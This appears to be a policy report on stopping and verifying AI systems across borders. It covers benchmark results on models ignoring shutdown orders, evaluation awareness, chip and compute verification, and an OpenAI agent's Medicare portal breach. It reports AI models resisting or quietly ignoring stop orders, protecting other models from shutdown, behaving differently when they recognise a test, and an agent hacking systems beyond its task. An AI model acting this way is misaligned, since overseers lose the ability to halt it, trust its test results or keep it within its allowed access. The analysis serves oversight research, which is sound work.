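| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 | 5 |
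| Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | US | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Fable 5 | US | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 | 23.0 | 1 |

The command-line results with the signature check do not prove that Chinese models are less safe, though an American official could read them that way. The worst figures come from Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small model with 27 billion parameters. Without the signature check, Anthropic's Fable 5 carried on more than three times as often as DeepSeek V4 Pro. The developer sessions also ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. C would learn more from testing the model it plans to buy than from asking where its developer is based.

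A hospital needs its agent to obey genuine stop orders and ignore false ones, but these needs conflicted in the tests with false orders. Gemini, which nearly always obeyed genuine orders, also obeyed 26 of the 32 false ones, so an attacker might be able to halt a hospital's agent by planting a sentence in a patient's file. Qwen obeyed none of the false orders, but on similar tasks without a signature check it also ignored almost half the orders meant to stop it. Signatures reduced the conflict but did not end it. In the developer sessions, about 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the order was genuine.

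Some models' stated reason for continuing was to finish the work first. Kimi K3 treated a stop order about its budget as a reason to hurry, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." In the software repairs, the models gave no reason in just over half the failures. In most failures on the two benchmarks, the model issued its next command without refusing or asking for a delay, so a monitoring system that looked only for refusals would miss them.

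Average rates also hide large differences within each model's results. Qwen ignored 6.1 per cent of orders in the developer sessions overall, but 18.2 per cent of the plainest ones, which simply told it to stop now. DeepSeek's failure rate on software repairs rose from 1.6 per cent near the start of a recording to 6.1 per cent near the end. Qwen's rate on the command line fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent between the same points, largely because it treated the order with less suspicion.

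The American models' rates are far below those of the 2025 experiments, but this is weak evidence of progress. Palisade gave models a chance to interfere with the shutdown, while Biyani and colleagues only asked for a response and blocked any commands. Biyani and colleagues also did not test whether a model would try to prevent the order from being sent, or whether a model that agreed to stop would stay stopped. All their tasks involved software, and the models' goals came from their instructions.

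A model may also fail to stop another model. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to preserve each other, and did so more when they knew other models were present. The researchers suggest that models may be copying how humans protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Whatever the cause, a hospital that uses one AI to monitor another should have a way to shut down the second without relying on the first.

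### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose a company orders its model to stop 300 times and the model always does. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of a clean record would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9 per cent. A tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. A 1 per cent failure rate would still mean 10,000 failures in a million stop orders.

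As a rule of thumb, the ceiling on the failure rate is three divided by the number of clean runs. Three thousand clean runs give a ceiling of 0.1 per cent, and a ceiling of one in a million takes about three million. A single failure in 300 runs raises the ceiling from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

The rule works only if the runs are independent. Each American model had no failures in about 3,000 tests on developer sessions, which would suggest a ceiling of 0.1 per cent on its failure rate. But those tests came from only 50 sessions, and a model that stops at one point in a session will probably stop at another. If all the tests within a session were effectively repeats, there would be only 50 independent tests and the ceiling would be about 6 per cent. The right figure lies between the two.

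Another problem is that random tests can miss failures in rare situations. Suppose the model always ignores a stop command in a situation that arises once in every 10,000 uses. A tester who draws 300 uses at random has only about a 3 per cent chance of seeing it, yet the model would fail about 100 times in a million uses. Those failures might also happen at the same time, because every copy has the same parameters. If the situation is a power cut, the agents in all of C's hospitals could ignore nurses' commands to stop on the same night.

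The tests must also resemble real use in language and subject. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than usual. C could reduce both problems by running its own tests on recordings from its hospitals, with patients' details removed. Biyani and colleagues' method suits this because testers can insert a stop order into almost any recording of an agent at work.

### What governments and standards bodies require

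An Arabic news report describes the Paris Call's commitment on interrupting models as a commitment to mechanisms for switching them off when necessary. Under that wording, a company could comply by installing a switch, without testing whether the model is disposed to stop.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Halting in a safe state matters in a hospital, for example, where an agent that stops halfway through changing a drug dose could do more harm than one that finishes. The article covers only high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, and not general-purpose models as such. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed it to 2 December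 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

The circuit breakers and one-click control in China's Framework 2.0 are also mechanisms. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, covers how people observe a system's state and take over control, and how to check that they can. It does not specify how often a language model must obey a stop order to pass.

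| Text | Disposition | Stop mechanism | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | No | Yes, voluntary | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 | No |
| AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Partly, since developers who follow the voluntary code assess loss of control | No | Yes, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |
| China's Framework 2.0 | No | Yes, as guidance | No |
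| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | No pass rate | Yes, voluntary | No |

Governments have written mostly about stop mechanisms, probably because engineers already know how to specify them. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops on factory machines, requires the stop to override every other function and forbids the machine from restarting just because someone resets the button. It doesn't have to address learned behavior, because a machine such as a lathe has none. The EU's code comes closest to addressing whether a model is disposed to stop, because it classifies a model that people can no longer reliably shut down as a loss of control, but it sets no maximum acceptable failure rate.

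### The June 2026 suspension

The US government showed in 2026 that legal power and a working mechanism can cut off access to a model without the model's help. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic removed access for all its customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied.

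Cutting off only foreigners would have been difficult because a hospital's account does not show its doctors' nationalities, and many customers had built the models into software that sends requests automatically. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that companies may have to control these requests as well as personal logins. It calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

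The government was concerned that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. CNN said it was Amazon, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It thought this did not justify recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use, but it obeyed the same day.

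Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the US government eased some restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June. Access began to return the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to deter and address security risks, and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

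This is encouraging for anyone who worries about a dangerous hosted model. One government stopped customers in every country from using two models, without a treaty and without asking C. The cut-off also covered access through other companies' services, such as Amazon's cloud.

For C's government, the same events are alarming. Its hospitals could have gone nearly three weeks without a system they relied on because of a private letter that, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details of the security concern. A future cutoff might be over a trade dispute. NDTV Profit reports that when Washington first eased the rules on Mythos 5, it gave access to a select group of American companies and government agencies. Neither side explained what had changed technically, so C could not judge whether the models were safer when they came back.

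A could answer that somebody must be able to act within hours, because a danger could spread while C's ministers discussed it. That is true of an agent attacking hospitals, but less convincing for a disputed flaw in a model's safeguards, where A could at least have explained its reasons and warned C's hospitals. Anthropic itself accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

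Hospitals could fall back on Anthropic's older models, which kept working. They would lose this fallback if A's next order covered every model its companies sell.

The suspension also restricted only access to the models and did not require every running copy to be stopped. The order still allowed Anthropic's American employees to use them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in one of OpenAI's own evaluations, so cutting off customers would not have stopped them. A government that wants to stop a company from running a model internally has to order that specifically.

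### Copies that nobody can recall

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's parameters, the letter of 12 June would have achieved very little. The company could have closed its own service, but people in D would have kept using their copies.

Qwen 3.8 27B, which had the worst average record in Biyani and colleagues' tests, is an open-weight model. At two bytes per parameter, it is about 54 gigabytes and fits on a cheap portable drive. Its developer, Alibaba, can release a version that stops more reliably, but nobody has to install it. China's government can give Alibaba orders about its next model but has almost no control over copies of this one abroad.

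Each person who runs a copy of the model controls its stop mechanism. D's government can order its residents to switch off their copies if the law allows it and it can find the servers, and cloud companies can refuse to host copies. Testing the original model's disposition provides little evidence about a copy that somebody has retrained, and Nayebi's theorem rules out a general method for certifying altered agents. Once the developer publishes the model, therefore, nobody can stop all the copies.

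Open weights also solve C's problem with A. A hospital that runs its own copy can switch it off without a foreign company's help, and Washington cannot cut off access to it by letter. Critics of the June suspension argued that it gave Chinese open-source developers valuable time. The suspension also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer those developers' models. E's government might see open weights differently, because it may never use the copies but could suffer an attack from one.

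### What a cross-border standard would have to say

A standard that C could rely on would need clauses on all three kinds of stopping. The figures below are starting points for negotiators.

1. **What the certificate covers.** It applies to one version of a model, with the instructions and tools that the developer supplies. If the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools, the tests start again. The Palisade results show why the instructions belong in this clause, since a few words moved one model's rate from 67 per cent to 2.

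2. **What counts as stopping.** After a valid order, the agent starts no new work on its task, reaches a safe state within a stated number of seconds and stays stopped until a person restarts it. Carrying on silently counts as a failure, and so does asking for more time. The hospital has to define the safe state, because A's engineers do not know what its agent must never leave half done.

3. **Who may give the order.** The hospital and the developer each have a digital key, and the model can check an order against it. Testers report how often the model ignores genuine orders and how often it obeys false ones. With a single combined score, a developer could improve one figure by making the other worse.

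4. **How testers measure the disposition.** They use at least 3,000 separate tasks in each language the hospital uses, with several wordings of the order, at early and late points in the work. A clean record would put the failure rate below about 0.1 per cent for tasks of that kind. They publish the worst result for any wording as well as the average. They also run a separate test of whether the model interferes with the switch or tries to prevent the order, without publishing details that would help anyone defeat a stop.

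5. **What happens if the model ignores the order.** The hospital and the developer each have a mechanism that works without the cooperation of that model or any other AI. They practise using it twice a year, including finding programs the agent has left running. The data centre in B keeps someone on duty who can carry out the developer's order at any hour.

6. **When a government may order a stop.** Each government names the authority that can give the order. The order identifies the model, says whether it covers customers' access or every running copy, and gives a reason and an end date. The authority sends it at once to the governments of countries where people use the model. Unless there is immediate danger, hospitals get enough time to move to another system, whatever the nationality of their staff. This would be the hardest clause for Washington to accept, because it would have ruled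 out much of what happened in June. A might agree to notify C but refuse to wait.

7. **What developers do before publishing parameters.** They test the model as released and again after deliberately retraining it to ignore stops. They give the results to the authority in clause 6 while it can still forbid publication, and they tell users that nobody will be able to recall the model. The certificate ends as soon as somebody alters a copy, so a hospital in C that adapted an open-weight model to its own language would have to repeat the tests in clause 4 or pay a laboratory to do it.

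## How one country could check another's AI systems

A government that relies on a standard for stopping AI needs to know whether the developer's country applies it. C can repeat some tests on a model its hospitals rent, but it cannot see what A's company is training next or what A's army runs. A rival has even more reason to know. If A and F, a rival that also trains frontier models, have agreed to limit the size of training runs and to test every large model before release, F will keep to the limit only as long as it believes that A does.

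Country A has secrets to protect even if it complies fully. Anyone who copied the model's parameters would have the model, and learning the company's training methods would help F's companies catch up. A's armed forces may be using some of the same chips. F has to assume that A may cheat and will show inspectors only what it wants them to see.

Checking another country's AI systems is harder in one respect than checking its nuclear weapons. Nuclear inspectors could count missiles, but an AI chip looks the same whether it is used to forecast the weather or to train a forbidden model.

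### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, divide the task into four questions:

1. Did the training and use that A declared really happen as A described?
2. If so, did it comply with the rules?
3. Did A's known data centres do anything else?
4. Does A have large data centres that it never declared?

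A government that wants to cheat needs to get past only one of these checks. If F would catch false records nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only three times in ten, the government would hide a data centre. F's chance of catching it would then be about three in ten, however good the checks on records became.

Researchers have moved from finding chips towards proving what the chips do. In 2024, Akash Wasil and colleagues reviewed ways of verifying AI agreements, including satellite and aerial surveillance, electricity monitoring, financial intelligence, inspections and whistleblower protection, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). In 2025, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart catalogued up to a hundred measures, including devices built into chips or attached to them. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight such proposals and finds that they pay more attention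 to controlling known chips than to finding hidden ones.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | How intrusive | How ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large undeclared data centres | Most sites below about 10 megawatts | Low | Usable now |
| Visits and video inspections | Missing or extra chips in a known building | What the chips compute | High for visits, lower for video | Mostly established |
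| Timing a chip's replies | A chip that has moved far away | What the chip computes | Low | New |
| Power meters and network recorders | Large undeclared work in a known data centre | Small jobs within the margin of error | High, because inspectors install equipment | Needs research and trials |
| Repeating parts of a training run | False training records | Runs that nobody declared | High, unless both sides trust the testing room | Partly developed |
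| Testing the finished model | Dangerous abilities and some bad behaviour | Behaviour that appears only outside tests | Moderate | In use, but unreliable |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that an employee knows about | Violations known only to a few loyal people | Moderate | Could start soon |

### Finding the chips

How easy a data centre is to find depends mostly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated search of satellite images that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. A 10-megawatt data centre holds about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Smaller ones are harder to tell from ordinary commercial buildings. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from one study that used public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.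 The threshold also applies only when nobody is trying to hide the building.

Sales records can also help trace AI chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, though it had located facilities holding only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred data centres of 10,000 chips each.

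New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip as it left. If they did this well, the country doing the checking would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

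F would then have to check that the chips stayed where A said they were. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates visits to data centres as established but invasive. It rates a second method, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply, as new but not invasive. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. This would show that the chip had not gone to another continent, but not which building it was in.

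The same paper argues that export controls are a good place to test in practice the methods that a treaty could use later. But a government subject to those controls may not want the same devices in its own data centres.

### What one data centre could hide

Country B hosts a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips, which A's company has declared. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. Baker and colleagues say that training commonly achieves about half of a chip's theoretical maximum, so the data centre performs roughly:

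> 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

That is about 4.3 × 10²³ a day, or 3.9 × 10²⁵ in 90 days. To break a limit, A would have to leave out of its report a share of capacity equal to the limit divided by what the whole data centre can do in the same period.

| Limit on one training run | Time for the whole data centre to reach it | Share needed over 90 days | Share needed over a year |
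|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.3 days | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 23 days | 26% | 6% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 231 days | Impossible | 63% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 6.3 years | Impossible | Impossible |

Most of these limits come from real proposals. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one sets the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP and two set it at 10²⁷. Under the strictest limit, A could break the agreement in 90 days with about 260 of its 10,000 chips, or 2.6 per cent. If A had ten such data centres, those 260 chips would be 0.26 per cent of the total.

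Whether F would notice depends on how precisely it can measure. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to look for missing computing:

- Inspectors count the hours each chip was active and compare them with the hours the declared work should have taken.
- They measure how much electricity the chips used and estimate the number of operations from that.
- They compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern they would expect from the declared work.

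In the first way, a small error can matter. If F's inspectors assume that training runs at 50 per cent of full speed, but A's engineers achieve 55 per cent, the declared work takes about 9 per cent fewer hours than the inspectors expect. A could use the spare hours for something else and still appear to account for everything. Over 90 days, the spare hours would yield about 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly four times the strictest limit but less than half of 10²⁵.

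To be safe, F could assume 55 per cent. An honest operator who achieved only 45 per cent then couldn't account for 18 per cent of its chips' hours, and F would suspect it of cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such operators become more efficient, possibly with payment, but F might not want to improve its rival's data centres.

Even ordinary conditions affect the measurements. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the work its chips completed varied by 1 or 2 per cent with the time of day. That is close to the 2.6 per cent that F would need to find under the strictest limit. Baker and colleagues expect measurements from outside the chips to work best where inspectors can tolerate sizeable errors, so these methods suit a limit of 10²⁶ much better than one of 10²⁴.

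A higher limit also makes hidden data centres less useful. An undeclared site with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days but would need more than six years to reach 10²⁶. The same arithmetic applies if A keeps 1,000 chips for its army and bars inspectors from them. F could probably tolerate a military exemption of that size under a limit of 10²⁶, but it would make an agreement with a limit of 10²⁴ nearly worthless.

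The drawback of a higher limit is that models below it may already be dangerous. Developers also need less computing each year to reach the same ability, so A and F would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would make the limit harder to check.

### Checking the records

A company in country A could save copies of its model at regular points during training, along with the data and code. Inspectors from country F would choose some stretches of training at random, repeat them on chips they trusted, and check whether they got nearly the same results as the company. If the record contained 1,000 stretches and 50 were false, checking 60 would expose at least one false stretch about 96 per cent of the time. If only five were false, the chance would be about one in four.

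Repeating a run can expose a false record, but not a run that nobody recorded. Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer may be able to fake records that pass the test, and that researchers have not fully solved this problem.

A second source of evidence is the data that moves into and out of the computers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording what passes between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. As the title indicates, A and F would not need a processor that both trusted. Agreeing on one would be hard for rivals that buy chips from different suppliers. The method provides raw evidence of how A used its declared computers, but is not designed to find undeclared ones.

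The chips could also keep records of their own work and sign them digitally. This would give inspectors the clearest view, but only if the chips are secure. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 flaws in the technologies that it and AMD use to protect data and confirm that a chip is running approved software. Designers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

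Some agreements would also restrict research, as Scher and colleagues want. Inspectors could look through training runs and data for forbidden methods. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that researchers could develop a method and train with it at a small secret site, where inspectors would have nothing to review. Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting the method if the researchers later needed a large monitored data centre to use it.

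### Asking the people who work there

A large violation usually needs many people. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff and other outside collaborators, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 with contributing to its Gemini models. Builders, electricians and suppliers may also know about a data centre that their government has not declared.

If 200 people knew of a violation and each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would report it that year would be about 87 per cent. With 20 people, it would be about 18 per cent. These figures assume that people decide independently, but employees share loyalties and fears, so the true figures could be much lower.

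A would need to give its staff a safe way to talk to inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees regularly visit an office that F's side has secured. If everyone went and stayed for the same length of time, A could not tell who had reported something. The two governments would agree on the questions in advance so that inspectors could not use the visits to collect trade secrets. Employees could also check parts of A's declaration against what they knew.

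Inspectors could also interview employees, who might contradict each other if they had agreed on a false story. Neither method needs new technology, so both are attractive for an early agreement. But a government could limit a secret project to a small group it trusts, and companies may need fewer people as AI does more of the work. A citizen who spoke to a rival's inspectors might also need asylum, and A could easily see an offer of asylum as recruiting spies.

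### Why tests say least about stopping

Suppose all these checks worked, and F knew exactly which models A had trained. F could then test them. If a model broke into a simulated bank, that would prove it can do so, but even if a model stopped every time the testers told it to, F couldn't be sure it would stop outside those tests.

Evaluators usually judge a clean record by assuming that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can make that assumption false. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests and always obeys orders to stop in those, but ignores 5 per cent of such orders when it thinks the situation is real. Testers will measure a failure rate of 1 per cent, but the rate will be 5 per cent in a hospital, where the model thinks every order is real. More tests of the same kind would only make the testers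 more confident in the wrong figure.

Models have become fairly good at telling tests from real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both and asked which were tests. Given a random test and a random real exchange, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Both models and people recognised tests more easily when the transcripts showed a model acting as an agent, the kind of work in which stopping matters most.

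Those results are for 2025 models, and the score measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it then behaves differently. Still, Casper and Mindermann reported in July 2026 that abilities and behaviours that undermine human control had become "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". They want evaluations that work even when a model knows it is being tested and might hide an ability or pretend to share its developers' aims. C can at least test with recordings from its own hospitals, but A is unlikely to give F recordings of its banks and ministries at work.

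F's second problem is that A may use a different model from the one it submitted. Inspectors could calculate a digital fingerprint of the submitted model, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one parameter, and later compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. But they would need trustworthy equipment in A's data centre, and the fingerprint would not cover the instructions and tools that A adds to the model. Inspectors could test the public version over the internet without such equipment, but that test would not cover A's private versions.

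Checks on computing offer little help here. The methods that Baker and colleagues study are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, but a company can change how a model responds to a stop order with much less computing. F might therefore detect a huge forbidden training run but miss a week of retraining that made an approved model ignore its operators.

### Testing in a room that neither side controls alone

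A might also refuse a test for fear that F would copy the model. F worries that A might see the questions in advance and train the model to pass. Baker and colleagues describe a testing room that could satisfy both sides.

F would supply and operate the computers inside. A would control the outer room, block radio signals and cables, and search people as they left. A's model and F's questions could go in, but only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", could come out, which is far too short to contain a stolen model. A could also have the program refuse any question that tried to read the model's parameters directly.

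The same idea can work without a special building if the chips are secure enough. Both sides encrypt their information and give access only to a program they have examined beforehand. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools. Britain and an American company had little reason to attack each other's equipment, though, so the pilot gives more evidence about convenience than about security between rivals.

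A one-word result also leaves out much of what F would want to know about how the model responds to an order to stop. If the model failed, F's engineers would need to know whether it had misunderstood the order or tried to avoid it. But the more detail they saw, the more they might learn about A's methods. A and F could agree in advance on a few extra facts to release after a failure, such as how many orders the model ignored and what kind of task it was doing.

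In both the White House accord and the Paris Call, companies promised to let in outside evaluators, which could be a start. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company for months, could see models before release and read the records of agents that only employees use, neither of which a visitor with a week's access to the finished product could do.

But an evaluator whom A's company chooses and pays will not reassure F. In nuclear arms control, each side sent its own inspectors, and the host's representatives accompanied them everywhere. Neither pledge gives a foreign government the right to send anyone, and no Chinese developer made either pledge. The pledges are more useful to C, if it can read the evaluators' findings, than to two rivals that suspect each other of cheating.

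### The Medicare portal

A simpler first step for governments is to check whether a company tells them when its AI has done something wrong. Disclosure can be slow, as Australia learned in 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, hacks into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieves public and non-public data |
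| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Government staff read the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has the weakness OpenAI described |

The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government was formally told.

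The GCSP article proposes a notice period of about 72 hours for serious incidents, close to the one in New York's RAISE Act. If that period had started when OpenAI recorded the breach, the notice would have been due by 15 August at the latest, 26 days before it arrived. But OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach, and a 72-hour rule would not have shortened that delay. A company that searches its records less often would find fewer incidents to report, so a deadline needs to come with a duty to look for them.

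The rule would also need to specify who must receive the notice, which the GCSP article does not do. Notifying officials in A within 72 hours would have satisfied such a rule even if nobody had told Australia. Whether the rule applies also depends on the kind of incident. The article's list includes "autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm", but Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the Medicare breach as minor. The breach would fit better under another item on the list, behaviour outside intended limits.

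Even three days may be too long for a weakness that others could exploit. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said attackers now need about 10 hours to exploit a newly discovered weakness, down from about two and a half years before AI. If that is right, the company should warn the system's owner immediately and send the full report to the regulator later.

At the time, OpenAI could decide whether to disclose the breach. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to members of the Australian parliament and described new internal controls. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

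In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. They include a regulator that can test models itself and compulsory reporting within a fixed time, though the government has not said how long companies will have. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. This is sensible, because a company that expects punishment for every report has a reason not to look for problems.

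Incident reports are a modest form of verification because they start with the company's own account, but the victim can check part of it. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, tested its portal and confirmed the weakness. It could also compare OpenAI's account of what the agent opened with its own records. If A's companies reported ten incidents accurately over several years, F would have some evidence of their honesty before it had to trust them about training runs. If F discovered that they had concealed an incident, that would be strong evidence against their honesty.

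The breach also shows the limits of the other methods. OpenAI found it only after a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". One agent researching health spending uses a tiny share of a data centre's capacity, so inspectors measuring A's electricity use could not have noticed the breach.

### Whether to sign now

People who favour an early agreement can point out that most of the necessary parts exist. Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be technically sufficient if governments carried it out today. Their confidence depends on how strict the plan is, since inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, and the uses that are hardest to check would be illegal. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if inspectors could not work out what the chips were doing, the authorities could cut the power to the building. It is much easier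 for F to confirm that a chip is off than that a running chip is doing only what A says.

The plan is still not easy to verify. Its limits are low enough that small hidden sites could break them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think finding such sites becomes impractical as limits fall. They also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is the question F most needs answered.

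Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They conclude that governments could eventually verify compliance with rules on large AI projects, but that someone could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They give no date. Engineers would have to design the devices, both sides would have to examine them, and factories might have to make millions. This could take years even with plenty of money, and each government would then have to let its rivals install the devices in its most valuable buildings.

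The two views concern different rules, so they conflict less than they seem to. A and F could already verify some things reasonably well by exchanging lists of data centres above 10 megawatts, comparing the lists with satellite images, visiting the centres, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, a secret site too small for satellites to find would need most of a year or longer to exceed it. F could accept that risk if it learned enough in that time to respond.

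F cannot yet verify a promise that every frontier model will stop when told to, even with full access to the models, because the available tests are unreliable. If A and F signed such a promise now, they should treat it as a statement of intent and keep mechanisms that can stop a model without its cooperation.

Two countries could learn how much to trust the other methods by trying them. Without risking anything important, each could open one civilian data centre for three months and let the other install its meters. The host's engineers would run a few undeclared jobs of different sizes, and the visitors would report what they found. If the visitors missed every job below a tenth of the data centre's capacity, both governments would know that a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP was too low for them to verify.

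## What would bring poorer countries and holdouts in

Two rivals could run a trial like that without anyone else. But most governments have no large data centre to open and no AI company to restrain, so they need another reason to join a regime.

Suppose joining would make country E give up 5 units of value, through passing laws, paying specialists and perhaps losing an investor who dislikes rules. The regime's tests on A's companies make E safer whether or not E is a member, so E's own membership adds safety worth only 1, and E stays out. Now suppose thirty countries are in E's position, and each one's membership is worth 1 to every country in the group. If all of them joined, each would gain 30 and give up 5. But any one of them could stay out, still gain 29 and give up nothing.

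The founders could offer aid worth 2 to members, impose a trade penalty of 3 on outsiders, or do both.

| What the founders do | E's result if it joins | E's result if it stays out | E's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − 5 = −4 | 0 | Out |
| Aid only | 1 − 5 + 2 = −2 | 0 | Out |
| Penalty only | 1 − 5 = −4 | −3 | Out |
| Aid and penalty | 1 − 5 + 2 = −2 | −3 | In |

In this example, only the combination works, and it still leaves E 2 worse off than if the founders had left it alone, so E would probably do as little as the rules allowed. For E to gain from joining, the aid would have to be worth more than 4.

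The model leaves out distrust. If E thinks there is only an even chance that the aid will arrive, the offer is worth 1, and E has no reason to prefer joining. Such doubts are reasonable, since rich countries promised in 2009 to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020 and, by the OECD's count, first met that target in 2022.

Pride and domestic politics are harder to put into numbers. India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it let five countries keep weapons that it denied to everyone else, and more aid would not have removed that objection. Within a country, the costs of joining may fall on a few data-centre owners with political connections, while the whole population shares the added safety. The penalty also hurts exporters in the countries that impose it, so E may doubt that those countries will go through with it.

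### What these governments say they want

Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that developing countries should not be "mere recipients of standards and norms that they did not adequately participate in shaping". The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) also quotes Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, warning that poor governance could leave such countries "dependent on technologies and rules designed elsewhere". Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, said many of the 128 delegations that raised AI at the General Assembly had asked who bears the risks and who answers for the harm.

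In November, an interviewer asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, whether an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models. She said yes to both and called the switch "a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026). The switch would help with a model that Barbadians use, but not with an agent that attacks the bank from a server in California. For that, Barbados would need the payment, or a government in A that stopped the agent.

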